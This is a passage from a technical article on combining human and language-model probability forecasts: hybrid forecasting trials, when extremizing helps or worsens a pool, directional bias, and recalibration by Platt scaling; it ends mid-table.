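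IARPA tested hybrid forecasting on a large scale before LLMs could produce the machine forecasts. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) describes the agency's Hybrid Forecasting Competition from one team's perspective. The machine forecasts came mainly from statistical models that extrapolate a data series. The trial ran from April to November 2019 with 398 questions. The team's 547 participants could see historical data, and about two thirds of them could also see model forecasts on some questions. A control group of 538 people saw neither.

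The best hybrid scored 0.3065 and the best control forecast 0.3398, on a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2. That is an improvement of about 10%, but little of it came from adding models to the pool. Benjamin and colleagues reconstructed the difference in steps:

- Applying the team's method of pooling to the control group's forecasts accounted for 31% of it. Their method extremized less, especially early in the season.
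- Adding the team's own participants brought the total to 97%. This step doubled the number of people in the pool, so it would probably have helped even if none of them had seen a model's forecast.
- Adding the model forecasts themselves supplied the last 3%.

The effects were somewhat larger when the researchers looked only at questions for which their strongest model had a forecast. Pools of people who had seen model forecasts scored 6% better than pools of people who had not, and adding the models to the pool improved scores by another 2% to 3%. None of these effects was statistically significant alone. The models were more useful when there were few human forecasts. When the researchers deleted human forecasts at random, the pool's accuracy fell less if it included models, which fits the higher weights that Tiwari and colleagues found on questions with little participation.

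The competition's models and people did well on different questions, with a correlation of only 0.3 between the scores of the best model and the best human pool. That explains why combining them could help, but two forecasters can do badly on different questions and still both give forecasts that are too high on average. Benjamin and colleagues report no signed errors, so the competition doesn't show whether combining forecasts changed any directional bias.

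### When more members make a pool worse

Adding forecasters can also reduce accuracy. In the summer 2026 season of FutureEval, Wilson found that the median of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, compared with −0.26 for the ten best.

For the spring season, Metaculus built teams of increasing size by adding bots in order of skill. The top bot alone scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten all scored around −2. Beyond ten, performance got worse until it leveled off at around 50 bots.

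Each bot that joined was probably less skilled than those already on the team, so this is not a clean test of shared error. But lower skill would not have made the team less accurate if it had only added independent noise. Suppose the ten best bots had independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the other 264 had independent errors with a standard deviation of 30 points. The mean of the ten would have an expected squared error of 0.001, compared with about 0.0003 for the mean of all 274. A median would benefit from the larger team in much the same way.

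The weaker bots must therefore have shared some errors, though not necessarily a bias towards Yes. Bots with poor search tools, for example, could all miss the same news and give forecasts close to the base rate. A better test would be to draw teams of different sizes at random from bots of similar skill, and compare the teams' signed errors as well as their scores.

The same data suggest that a pool of Pros and top bots would beat either team. The Pros did better on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the teams' overall scores were nearly equal even though they disagreed on many questions. When two forecasters are equally accurate, the best pool weights them equally, and any disagreement between them makes it more accurate than either one. The pool's Brier score would therefore improve whether or not the teams shared a bias.

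### A hybrid crowd with measured bias

*Wisdom from Diversity* (Abels and Lenaerts, 2025) measured bias as well as accuracy, though in judging news headlines rather than forecasting events. People and 18 language models rated how likely each headline was to be real on a five-point scale, and the study converted the ratings to probabilities from 0 to 1. Half the headlines were genuine. In the other half, the researchers had swapped the groups mentioned, for example by changing a headline about men being better off than women to say the reverse.

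The clearest bias concerned ethnicity. The table shows how much more probability each pool gave to real headlines with good news for white people than to real headlines with good news for African Americans. The correct answer was always 1, so the gap equals the difference between the average signed errors on the two kinds of headline. Each pool has eight members, and the "best models" are those with the highest scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

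| Pool | Accuracy, all headlines | Bias, genuine ethnicity headlines |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple average** | | |
| Humans | 61.1% | +0.17 |
| Models | 65.2% | +0.24 |
| Humans and models | 64.1% | +0.21 |
| Humans and best models | 67.8% | +0.23 |
| **Weights learned for each topic** | | |
| Humans | 74.9% | +0.08 |
| Models | 70.1% | +0.14 |
| Humans and models | 77.7% | +0.05 |
| Humans and best models | 81.3% | +0.04 |

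With simple averaging, the hybrid's bias of +0.21 was almost exactly halfway between the humans' and the models'. A hybrid using only the best models was more accurate than any other simple average, including the average of the best models alone (65.4%), but it was more biased than the humans.

Averaging can even make a bias easier to detect. Fewer than half of the models showed a statistically significant gender bias on their own, but the models' average showed one on the altered headlines, because averaging removed noise and left the bias they shared.

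Learned weights reduced the bias in every group, most of all in the hybrids. All 18 models had a positive bias on the genuine ethnicity headlines, from +0.06 to +0.33, so no ordinary weighted average of them could fall below +0.06. The hybrids' bias fell to +0.05 and +0.04, which suggests they drew on people who were less biased than any model or biased in the opposite direction. People also differed more than models in which headlines they got wrong. On a scale where 0 means two members' mistakes are unrelated and 1 means they overlap as much as possible, pairs of humans averaged 0.39 and pairs of models 0.86.

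These weights came from other headlines whose correct answers the researchers already knew. A forecasting pool would need each member's record on resolved questions about similar topics, and a newly released model doesn't have one.

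## Why did extremizing work in geopolitical forecasting tournaments?

Extremizing worked mainly because an average of many forecasts is closer to 50% than the forecasters' combined evidence justifies. Each forecaster has only part of the evidence, and averaging doesn't add the parts together. Random error also pulls averages towards 50%. A less general reason is that most of the tournament questions resolved No, so pushing low forecasts lower usually moved them towards the outcome.

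### The tournament

Five university-based teams competed in IARPA's Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) tournament from 2011 to 2015, each recruiting its own forecasters. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) count more than a million forecasts on over 500 events.

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the Good Judgment Project's first two seasons, from September 2011 to April 2013. The first season started with 2,246 participants and the second with 1,648, including several hundred each time who traded on prediction markets. The two seasons had 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average. Participants could update their forecasts at any time, but they made fewer than two forecasts per question on average.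 The project paid them a fixed sum regardless of accuracy and ranked the best forecasters on leaderboards.

The tournament's Brier score added the squared errors for Yes and No, so it ranged from 0 to 2. On a binary question, this is twice the score used elsewhere in these sections. Each question's score was the average over the days the question was open.

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää and colleagues) analyzed 123 events from the second season, of which only 23 happened. A forecaster who always said less than 50% would therefore have been on the right side of 50% for 81% of them. By comparison, the project's best pooled forecasts were on the right side for 86.2% of all daily forecasts, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014).

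The project's scores are stronger evidence. It scored 60% better than the simple average of forecasts from an untrained control group whose members worked alone, and 40% better than the other teams. Tetlock and colleagues credit recruitment, training and teamwork with roughly 10% each, and the "log-odds-extremizing algorithm" with a further 35% over unweighted averaging.

Extremizing probably doesn't account for all of that 35%. Mellers and colleagues say that the best algorithm also gave some forecasters more weight than others and discounted old forecasts. When participants make fewer than two forecasts on a question that stays open for three months, an unweighted average includes many stale forecasts, so discounting them could have helped a lot on its own. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* compares the project's polls with its prediction markets. Market prices beat the simple mean of the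 polls, but team polls beat the markets after the researchers had discounted old forecasts, weighted forecasters by past performance and recalibrated the result. This comparison also doesn't show how much each step contributed.

### Two reasons to extremize an average

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why averages tend to be too close to 50%. One reason is random error, which pulls the mean towards the middle because the probability scale ends at 0 and 1. The median avoids this problem, and the average of log odds arguably does too.

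The other reason applies to all three kinds of pool. Each forecaster hedges because they lack evidence that others have, and averaging the forecasts doesn't remove that hedging.

Baron and colleagues show that one formula, with different settings for the mean and the median, can roughly correct both effects. They add that comparing the two can help tell the effects apart. If the mean needs more extremizing than the median, random error near the ends of the scale is a likely cause of the difference.

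The average forecast needed to be pushed towards 0% or 100% even though individual forecasters were, if anything, too confident. Mellers and colleagues found that, at every level of confidence, the outcome forecasters thought more likely happened less often than they expected. When forecasters gave 100% in the first fifth of the time a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time.

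Noise can make individual forecasters overconfident while making their average underconfident. Suppose many events each have an 80% chance. Half the forecasters have log odds that are 2 too high, so they say 97%, and the other half have log odds that are 2 too low, so they say 35%. The first group is overconfident because the events happen only 80% of the time. But the average forecast is 66%, which is underconfident because it is below 80%.

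### Three advisers who each say 70%

Suppose an event has a base rate of 50%, and three advisers each study it and forecast 70%. The base rate is odds of 1 to 1 and each forecast is odds of 7 to 3, so each adviser has seen evidence that is 7/3 times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't.

If all three read the same report, there is only one piece of evidence, and the pooled forecast should stay at 70%. If each has a separate piece of evidence, the odds are multiplied three times:

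(7/3)³ = 343/27 ≈ 12.7

These odds correspond to a probability of 93%. "Separate" here means that, once the outcome is known, one adviser's evidence gives no further information about what the others saw.

If two advisers read the same report and the third has separate evidence, the odds are (7/3)², which gives 84%. Multiplying the average log odds by 1, 2 or 3 produces the same three answers. In this example, the right extremizing factor is the number of separate pieces of evidence.

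The mean, the median and the average of log odds are all 70% in every case. As with the coin drawn from a basket, the forecasts alone aren't enough to tell which case applies.

### Two models of how much to extremize

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, represent the caution with a single number, a. If p is the probability that a forecaster should give and pᵢ is what forecaster i does give, then:

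ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) = (1/a) × ln(p/(1 − p)) + eᵢ

Here eᵢ is random error with mean zero. Averaging the log odds removes most of the error, and multiplying the average by *a* corrects for the forecasters' caution. On data from over 1,300 forecasters and 69 geopolitical events, the method beat several widely used ways of pooling forecasts.

The 2015 book *Superforecasting*, quoted in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, illustrates the usual size of the adjustment by raising a pooled forecast of 70% to perhaps 85% and lowering one of 30% to 15%. Both changes multiply the log odds by about 2.

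The logit model estimates a from data as a property of the crowd, but it doesn't explain why a crowd would have a particular value. The partial-information model of Satopää and colleagues does. In this model, many small pieces of information bear on an event, some for it and some against it, and the event happens if their total is positive. Each forecaster sees the total of only some of the pieces and gives the correct probability given that information. The BIN model, which separates bias, information and noise, starts from the same idea but allows forecasters to make mistakes.

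Suppose each of n forecasters has a share δ of all the information, and any two of them have a proportion λ of their information in common. The best pooled forecast then multiplies the average by a fixed factor on the probit scale, which closely resembles log odds:

factor = m × √(1 − δ)/√(1 − mδ), where m = n/[1 + (n − 1)λ]

The quantity m is Clemen and Winkler's equivalent number of independent sources, with information overlap in place of correlation. When each forecaster has only a little of the information, the factor is close to m. The table shows the factor when each forecaster has a tenth of the information, and how it changes an average forecast of 70%.

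| Information in common | Three forecasters | Ten forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 (70%) | 1.00 (70%) |
| 80% | 1.16 (73%) | 1.23 (74%) |
| 50% | 1.54 (79%) | 1.91 (84%) |
| 20% | 2.29 (89%) | 4.23 (99%) |

A factor of about 2 would therefore suit ten forecasters who share half of their information. Adding forecasters changes the factor a lot when overlap is low, but only a little when it is high. Forecasts from people who work together or use the same sources need less extremizing than forecasts from people with different backgrounds.

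The factors in the table use only the information in the forecasters' probabilities. Satopää and colleagues also compare the average with an ideal forecast based on all the information that any of the forecasters used. The factor that would turn the average into this ideal forecast varies from question to question. Its distribution is symmetric, with a center above 1 unless all the forecasters use the same information. Moving the average slightly away from 50% is therefore more likely than not to bring it closer to the ideal forecast.

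The same result doesn't justify extremizing by a large factor. The distribution of the ideal factor has very long tails, so the ideal factor on a particular question can be far from its typical value. It is negative when the average forecast and the ideal forecast are on opposite sides of 50%, and extremizing then moves the forecast in the wrong direction.

### Calibrated forecasters have an uncalibrated average

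Extremizing can work even when no forecaster is too cautious. In 2010, Ranjan and Gneiting proved that a weighted average of calibrated probability forecasts is uncalibrated if at least two forecasts that differ from each other have positive weight. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) extends the theorem to forecasts of quantities such as economic growth.

The reason is a short piece of algebra. Let y be the outcome, xᵢ the forecasts, wᵢ their weights and x̄ the weighted average. For a calibrated forecaster, E[yxᵢ] = E[xᵢ²]. Taking the weighted average of both sides gives E[yx̄] = ΣwᵢE[xᵢ²]. If the average were calibrated too, E[yx̄] would equal E[x̄²]. But the difference between the two is:

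ΣwᵢE[xᵢ²] − E[x̄²] = ΣwᵢE[(xᵢ − x̄)²]

The right-hand side is the forecasters' disagreement from Krogh and Vedelsby's formula, and it is positive whenever the forecasts differ. So when the average forecast rises by one percentage point, the chance of the event rises by more than one point. In a straight-line fit, it rises by 1 + disagreement/Var(x̄) points.

*Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (Guo, Li and Mu, 2026) gives an example that shows how large the effect can be. Two weather forecasters are both calibrated, but they give different probabilities of rain in different parts of a season.

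| | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 33% | 33% | 67% |
| Forecaster 2 | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Average | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| Days with rain | 67% | 0% | 67% |

The last row follows from the first two. It must rain on 67% of days in the first third, because that is the only time Forecaster 2 says 67%. Forecaster 1 says 33% throughout the first two thirds, so there can be no rain in the middle third.

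It rains on 44% of days over the whole season, and the average forecast is too close to that figure in all three periods. The disagreement is three times the variance of the average, so the formula moves the average four times as far from 44%, which gives exactly 67%, 0% and 67%. Pushing the forecasts away from 50% instead would leave the 50% forecasts unchanged.

### Away from 50% or away from the base rate?

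Satopää and Ungar define extremizing as moving a forecast away from the base rate. In a place where it rains on 20% of days, they say, an average forecast of 30% should go up. Ordinary extremizing would lower it because it is below 50%.

Returning to the three advisers shows how much this can matter. The last column multiplies their average log odds by 3.

| Base rate | Each adviser says | Same evidence | Separate evidence | Log odds tripled |
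|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 70% | 93% | 93% |
| 20% | 70% | 70% | 99.5% | 93% |
| 20% | 30% | 30% | 56% | 7% |

In the last row, each adviser has found evidence that raises the chance from 20% to 30%. Three separate pieces of such evidence together raise it to 56%, but tripling the log odds of a 30% forecast lowers it to 7%.

Extremizing away from the base rate by a factor a means multiplying the average log odds by a and adding (1 − a) times the log odds of the base rate. This is Platt scaling with an intercept. For a base rate of 20% and a factor of 2, the intercept is +1.39, which moves forecasts towards Yes.

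The base rate in the tournament was about 19%, yet ordinary extremizing away from 50% improved the forecasts. One possible explanation is that participants didn't know the base rate and hedged towards 50%. Another is that most of them overestimated the probability of change. Extremizing by a factor of 2 lowers a pooled forecast of 30% to 16%, which helps if such forecasts are generally too high, whether or not the forecasters had separate evidence. The later analysis of the project's data by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues supports the second explanation, since extremizing reduced the measured bias. Extremizing may therefore have worked partly because many questions resolved No and the crowd leaned towards Yes.

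### Gains among superforecasters

Satopää and colleagues tested the partial-information model on 44 superforecasters' forecasts of the 123 events from the second season, with 17 to 34 people forecasting each event. The method estimated δ and λ separately for each event, using only how far the forecasts were from 50% and from each other, so it needed no past outcomes.

The mean had a Brier score of 0.132 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average of log odds scored 0.128. The model's pooled forecast scored 0.123, an improvement of 7% on the mean and 4% on the average of log odds. Always forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.152. More than half of the improvement over the mean came from better calibration, and the rest came from better separating events that happened from events that didn't. The scores have no confidence intervals, and with 123 events the gain could partly be luck.

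The gain is much smaller than the 35% credited to the project's algorithm, as the model predicts for this group. Satopää and colleagues report that the average forecast of a superforecaster team often needs little or no extremizing. Superforecasters know more to begin with, share what they find, and forecast more often. Mellers and colleagues counted 7.8 forecasts per question from each superforecaster, compared with 1.6 from each member of an ordinary team. If twelve forecasters each had 60% of the relevant information and any two had 95% of theirs in common, the formula would give an extremizing factor of only 1.09 and raise an average forecast from 70% to 72%.

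The 44 superforecasters came from several teams of twelve, and members of different teams probably had less information in common than teammates did. That might be why extremizing still helped somewhat when all 44 forecasters were pooled.

The right factor depends on the crowd, so a value that worked in one tournament may not suit another. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* questions extremizing partly because the analyst has to choose the factor. Satopää and colleagues reply in effect that a model with one parameter is hard to overfit. That is true for the questions used to fit the model, but it doesn't help if the next group of forecasters shares more information. In IARPA's later Hybrid Forecasting Competition, one team improved on the control group's pooled forecasts with a method that extremized less.

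### Did the scoring reward extremizing?

Sempere and Lawsen argue in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that the tournament's score could reward distorted probabilities because a question may close early. If an event happens ten days into a hundred-day question, the score averages the errors over only those ten days. If it never happens, the score averages the errors over all hundred days, and many later days with forecasts near zero dilute the early errors.

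In one of their examples, an event has a 60% chance of happening halfway through a question's life and no chance afterwards. A forecaster who honestly says 60% in the first half and 0% in the second has an expected score of 0.168, where lower is better. Raising the 60% to 75% improves the score to 0.150. Under a score that doesn't give early closings extra weight, the same change worsens the result from 0.240 to 0.2625. The extra weight therefore makes exaggeration improve the expected score by about 11% instead of worsening it by about 9%, a difference of about 20 percentage points.

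Sempere and Lawsen estimate that such effects could have given the Good Judgment Project an undeserved advantage of 10% to 20%. They think it would have won anyway, given its reported lead of 35% to 72%. They are unsure how much the flaw contributed to the findings on extremizing but "subjectively estimate it to be small". Good Judgment told them it had known about the flaw and raised it with IARPA during the tournament, but that other participants voted not to correct it.

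Another reason to think the effect on extremizing was small is that the flaw rewards higher probabilities of change, not more extreme probabilities in general. Suppose the event in the example has a 20% chance instead of 60%. Extremizing with a factor of 2 lowers the forecast to 6%, which worsens the tournament's score from 0.144 to 0.179, but the proper score only from 0.160 to 0.180. The flaw therefore penalizes extremizing on low-probability questions, which were the majority in the tournament.

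The scoring in the test on 123 events also avoids the problem, because each event gets one pooled forecast and an ordinary Brier score. But the project's leaderboards averaged each participant's score over the days a question was open, so they too rewarded high early probabilities of change. This incentive may have contributed to the forecasters' lean towards change, although nobody has tested that and participants may not have noticed the incentive.

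### What extremizing takes for granted

The case for extremizing assumes that forecasters stay too close to 50% because each lacks some of the others' evidence, and that they are not all misled in the same direction. The logit model multiplies log odds but adds no constant, so it can describe forecasts that are too close to 50% but not a shift towards Yes. It also treats the forecasters' remaining errors as independent, which rules out a shared mistake about a particular question. The partial-information model and Ranjan and Gneiting's theorem both assume that every forecaster is calibrated, so none of them leans towards Yes or No over the whole set of questions.

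It may be impossible to tell from the forecasts alone that the assumption has failed. Three advisers who have all read the same false report can each say 70%, and so can three advisers with separate and reliable evidence. Tripling the log odds raises the pooled forecast to 93% in both cases.

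## What does extremizing do to a pool that is already biased?

Extremizing enlarges a shift. If a pool's log odds are too high by a constant c, multiplying them by a gives:

a × (true log odds + c) = a × true log odds + a × c

Multiplying the pool's log odds by a increases the shift from c to ac. It also multiplies the true log odds by a, although they were already right. The table uses a shift of c = 0.8 towards Yes and a factor of a = √3, about 1.73. Two recent studies have tried this factor on language models.

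| True probability | Pool | Pool after extremizing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 8% |
| 30% | 49% | 48% |
| 40% | 60% | 66% |
| 70% | 84% | 95% |

The pool's forecasts start out too high for all four events. Extremizing lowers forecasts that are below 50% and raises those above it. The pool's forecast is 50% when the true probability is 31%, so extremizing improves forecasts for events less likely than 31% and worsens them for more likely events. The forecast for the 10% event ends up close to the truth because the pool's upward bias and the downward effect of extremizing nearly cancel.

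### Why the score can improve anyway

Suppose 85 of 100 questions are about events with a true probability of 10%, and the other three probabilities apply to five questions each. The next table compares this set with one in which all four probabilities are equally common. The arrows show the effect of extremizing.

| Questions | Expected base rate | Directional bias | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
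| 85 at 10%, 5 each at 30%, 40% and 70% | 15.5% | +0.110 → +0.019 | 0.122 → 0.118 |
| 25 at each probability | 37.5% | +0.156 → +0.168 | 0.213 → 0.228 |

On the first set, extremizing improves the score and brings the average signed error close to zero, but it doesn't remove the bias. The forecasts for the 85 unlikely events are now about 2 points too low, while those for the other 15 are 23 points too high on average, up from 17. These errors offset each other in the average, so an analyst might conclude that the bias was gone. On the second set they don't offset each other, and the same correction makes both the bias and the score worse.

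Asking each question in reverse would reveal the shift. The pool gives 60% to the event with a true probability of 40%, and it would give 77% to that event not happening. Extremizing raises these forecasts to 66% and 89%. The log odds of the two forecasts should sum to zero, but they sum to 2c before extremizing and 2ac afterwards, however likely the event is.

Extremizing worked in the geopolitical tournaments, but the base rate there was about 19%, so this is weak evidence that it would help a biased pool on questions with a different base rate.

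### Which faults extremizing repairs

The next table applies the factor √3 to the earlier invented forecasts with compression, a shift of 0.5 and common question-level error.

| True probability | Compression | Shift towards Yes | Common question-level error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% → 14% | 15% → 5% | 22% → 10% |
| 20% | 32% → 21% | 29% → 18% | 12% → 3% |
| 30% | 38% → 30% | 41% → 35% | 42% → 36% |
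| 60% | 56% → 60% | 71% → 83% | 44% → 40% |
| **Average squared error** | **0.012 → 0.0005** | **0.009 → 0.014** | **0.015 → 0.018** |

Extremizing almost eliminates the compression, but a different amount of compression would need a different factor. The shifted forecasts improve on the three unlikely events but get much worse on the likely one.

With common question-level error, the effect of extremizing depends on where the error has moved the pooled forecast. The forecast for the 60% event is 44%, which is on the wrong side of 50%, and extremizing always moves such a forecast further from the truth. The forecast for the 20% event is on the correct side but already too low, so extremizing makes it worse. The other two forecasts improve because the error had pulled them towards 50%. On the ceasefire question from the first section, where the pooled forecast was 70% and the answer was No,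 extremizing raises the forecast to 81% and the squared error from 0.49 to 0.66.

Past outcomes can show whether extremizing would help. If events with a forecast of p happen with frequency f, changing the forecast to q changes the expected Brier score by:

(q − p)(p + q − 2f)

When extremizing raises a forecast, the score improves only if the events happen more often than the midpoint between the original and extremized forecasts. With a factor of √3, 70% becomes 81%, which helps only if events given 70% happen more than 76% of the time. Similarly, 30% becomes 19%, which helps only if events given 30% happen less than 24% of the time.

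### A test in which √3 helped

In their report on the AIA Forecaster, Alur and colleagues say that language models hedge towards 50%. They suspect the cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a kind of post-training in which people's ratings of a model's answers shape its behavior. One of their examples is unconvincing. OpenAI's model o3 gave a 60% chance that a corporate bond index would rise over a month. Its answer included the fact that the index had risen in about 61% of months, so 60% was a reasonable forecast even though the index then rose.

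Their scores are better evidence. On 498 ForecastBench questions, the mean of ten o3 forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1140. The researchers then tried several corrections, either fixing the factor at √3 in advance or fitting the correction to outcomes from the other ForecastBench questions or an older dataset.

| Correction | Fixed at √3 | Fitted on ForecastBench | Fitted on the older dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
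| Platt scaling of the mean | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Average log odds, extremized | 0.1085 | – | – |
| Curve of any shape that never falls | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Straight line | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

Platt scaling with the factor fixed at √3 is just extremizing, and it improved the score by 5.6%. The report gives the same score, 0.1076, for the complete system, in which a supervisor agent revises the forecasts before the correction, so some of the improvement may come from the supervisor. Extremizing the average log odds without the supervisor still scored about 5% better than the mean.

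All the fitted corrections did worse when fitted on the older dataset, and Platt scaling lost about half its gain. A correction that suits one set of questions may therefore be too strong or too weak for another.

The largest improvements came from forecasts between 60% and 80%, followed by those between 20% and 40%. By the midpoint rule, events in the higher range must have happened more often than forecast and events in the lower range less often, which is the pattern compression produces. There could still have been a small shift towards Yes, but a large one would have made the forecasts in the higher range too high, so raising them would have worsened the score.

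The best extremizing factor was 2.27 for the AIA Forecaster and 1.72 for the superforecasters' median on the same questions. Because the human median also improved, hedging by language models may not fully explain the benefit of extremizing. The superforecasters in that survey had worked largely alone, so they probably had less evidence in common than the tournament teams, whose forecasts needed little extremizing.

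### A test in which √3 did not help

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) applied the same factor to forecasts by GPT-5.1, as a baseline for its own method of making related forecasts consistent. The Brier score got 1.7% worse, from 0.1517 to 0.1542, whereas the earlier result would have suggested an improvement. The paper doesn't report a confidence interval for this change, so it could be due to chance.

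The two tests differed in several ways. The table shows the variation between runs as a standard deviation, calculated from how much averaging ten runs improved each model's score.

| | Alur and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | o3 with search | GPT-5.1 with search |
| Forecast extremized | Mean of ten runs | Single run |
| Variation between runs | 7 points | 11 points |
| Questions | 498, from July 2024 | 1,587, from May to July 2026 |
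| Weight of market questions | About 15% | 50% |
| Base rate | Not reported | Not reported |
| Brier score | 0.1140 → 0.1076 | 0.1517 → 0.1542 |

The most plausible explanation is that Yuan and colleagues extremized single runs. They describe the forecasts as an ensemble mean, but the score before extremizing, 0.1517, is that of a single run. The mean of ten runs scored 0.1417, and they report no extremized version of it.

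A single run contains all the random variation that averaging would reduce, and extremizing magnifies that variation near 50%, where a factor of √3 triples the variance. For GPT-5.1's single runs, the variance would rise from 0.011 to 0.033, adding 0.022 to the expected Brier score of forecasts close to 50%. Extremizing the mean of ten runs would add only about 0.002. The increase is smaller for forecasts further from 50%, and extremizing reduces the variation for those below about 25% or above 75%. Since the loss over all questions was only 0.0025, the magnified variation could account for it.

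Yuan and colleagues also found that multiplying every probability by the same number below 1 improved the score by 1.2%, so GPT-5.1's higher forecasts tended to be too high. Noise would have this effect because it makes single forecasts overconfident, but so would a lean towards Yes.

Yuan and colleagues gathered some evidence about bias by also asking each question in reverse, so that the two probabilities should sum to 100%. In single runs, the sum was typically off by 22 points (root mean square), and extremizing increased this gap to 27. Extremizing would widen the gap whether it came from bias or from random differences between the two answers. Averaging ten runs cut the gap to 11 points, so most of it was random.

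If GPT-5.1 leaned towards Yes by the same amount on both versions of a question, the gap would average twice the lean. A typical gap of 11 points therefore limits the average lean to about 5 points in either direction, so a large shift is an unlikely explanation. However, this check would not detect a lean that reverses with the wording, such as a tendency to overestimate the chance of change however the question is phrased.

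GPT-5.1 may also hedge less than o3, though its prompt asked for well-calibrated forecasts and warned that the scoring would penalize overconfidence. That warning would more likely increase hedging than reduce it, and Alur and colleagues had found that prompt changes did little to reduce hedging.

The choice of questions could also matter. If more of the 2026 events had forecasts on the wrong side of 50%, the same factor would do more harm. Yuan and colleagues do not report extremized scores separately for market and data-series questions, and neither study reports average signed errors.

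Applying √3 to both single runs and ten-run means of both models on the same questions would separate these explanations, but nobody has published that comparison. A fitted slope for GPT-5.1 would also help. A slope above 1 for the ten-run mean but not for single runs would suggest that noise is the explanation.

### Extremizing away from the base rate

The factor √3 comes from a result about a different operation. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, considered experts who estimate any quantity, such as economic growth, and an analyst who knows the prior, meaning the best estimate before anyone has seen evidence. For a yes-or-no event, the prior is the base rate. Their rule moves the average away from it in a straight line:

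new estimate = prior + d × (average − prior)

They looked for the factor d with the best guarantee in the worst case, assuming roughly that each additional expert's evidence adds less than the last. For k experts, it is:

d = k(√(3k² − 3k + 1) − 2)/(k² − k − 1)

This gives a factor of 1.29 for two experts and 1.62 for ten, approaching √3 as the number of experts grows. With five experts, the rule guarantees at least 41% of the improvement over the prior that someone with all the experts' evidence would achieve, compared with 34% for plain averaging.

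The formula gives 1 for a single expert, which means no extremizing, so it doesn't support using √3 on the single runs that Yuan and colleagues tested. Ten runs of one model also aren't ten experts with different evidence, and experts with the same evidence need no extremizing in Neyman and Roughgarden's model.

The guarantee applies to straight-line moves away from the prior, but both model studies multiplied log odds, which moves forecasts away from 50%. A straight-line move can also produce impossible probabilities. With a base rate of 20% as the prior and an average forecast of 70%, multiplying the gap between them by √3 moves the forecast to 107%.

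The factor can still work well in practice. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* tested the factor on 899 resolved Metaculus questions, where it beat most other methods and did about as well as a constant factor optimized for the data.

Using the base rate corrects the direction of extremizing, but it doesn't remove a shift. The next table again uses the pool with a shift of 0.8 and the set of 100 mostly unlikely events. All the adjustments are in log odds, and the last column shows error against the true probabilities.

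| Adjustment | True 10% | True 30% | True 40% | True 70% | Bias | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 49% | 60% | 84% | +0.110 | 0.013 |
| Extremize away from 50% | 8% | 48% | 66% | 95% | +0.019 | 0.008 |
| Extremize away from 15.5% | 24% | 76% | 87% | 98% | +0.176 | 0.041 |
| Move halfway to 15.5% | 18% | 29% | 34% | 49% | +0.051 | 0.007 |

Extremizing away from the base rate makes this pool much worse. The event with a true probability of 10% is below the base rate of 15.5%, but the shift raised its forecast to 20%, so extremizing raises the forecast further. Extremizing away from 50% had lowered that forecast, which hid the bias. An analyst who wants to extremize from the base rate therefore has to remove the shift first, for example with a fitted intercept.

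### When to move forecasts the other way

The last row of the table is an example of anti-extremizing. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) also defines extremizing as a move away from the base rate, and calls a move toward it anti-extremizing.

Anti-extremizing can be right even when every expert is calibrated, because an average may count shared evidence twice. In one example, two experts estimate the chance that a borrower will default. Both initially consider every default rate equally likely, so an expert who has seen d defaults among n earlier loans should estimate a chance of (d + 1)/(n + 2).

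Suppose two experts have each seen two loans. The first saw two defaults and says 75%, and the second saw one default and says 50%. Their average is 62.5%. If they saw four different loans, three of the four defaulted and the best joint forecast is 4/6, or 67%, so the average should be extremized. If they had one loan in common, it must have defaulted, because both of the first expert's loans did. Two of the three loans then defaulted and the best joint forecast is 3/5, or 60%, so the average should be anti-extremized.

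Lichtendahl and colleagues tested their method on three machine-learning models' forecasts of whether home loans would default and whether used cars were defective. The data covered about a million loans, 8.5% of which defaulted, and about 73,000 cars, 12.3% of which were defective. Their best combination extremized the average forecast about 80% of the time and anti-extremized it the rest of the time. It scored slightly better than the existing methods they compared it with. The machine-learning models had many thousands of similar past cases to learn from, which forecasters of geopolitical events rarely have.

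Language models that read the same articles also share evidence, which is one reason to make their forecasts less extreme. Noise is another reason, and Li and colleagues had success moving their forecasts towards 30%.

In the table, moving the shifted pool halfway to the base rate gives the lowest squared error of the four rows and cuts the bias by more than half. But it does this by making the forecasts more alike, so the event with a true probability of 70% gets a forecast of only 49%. Moving the forecasts all the way to the base rate would remove the directional bias, but every event would get 15.5%, and the forecasts would no longer distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

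## When can recalibration on past outcomes remove the bias?

Recalibration can remove a shift or compression in the forecasts if it stays the same from one set of questions to the next. Measuring this bias reliably usually requires the outcomes of a few hundred similar questions. Recalibration can't correct a mistake specific to one question.

### What the slope and the intercept repair

In Platt scaling, the slope a corrects forecasts that are too close to 50% when it is above 1, and forecasts that are too extreme when it is below 1. The intercept b corrects a shift. The table shows three faulty pools and, for each, the correction that restores the true probabilities exactly.

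| True probability | Shifted by +0.8 | Log odds halved | Halved, then shifted by +0.8 |
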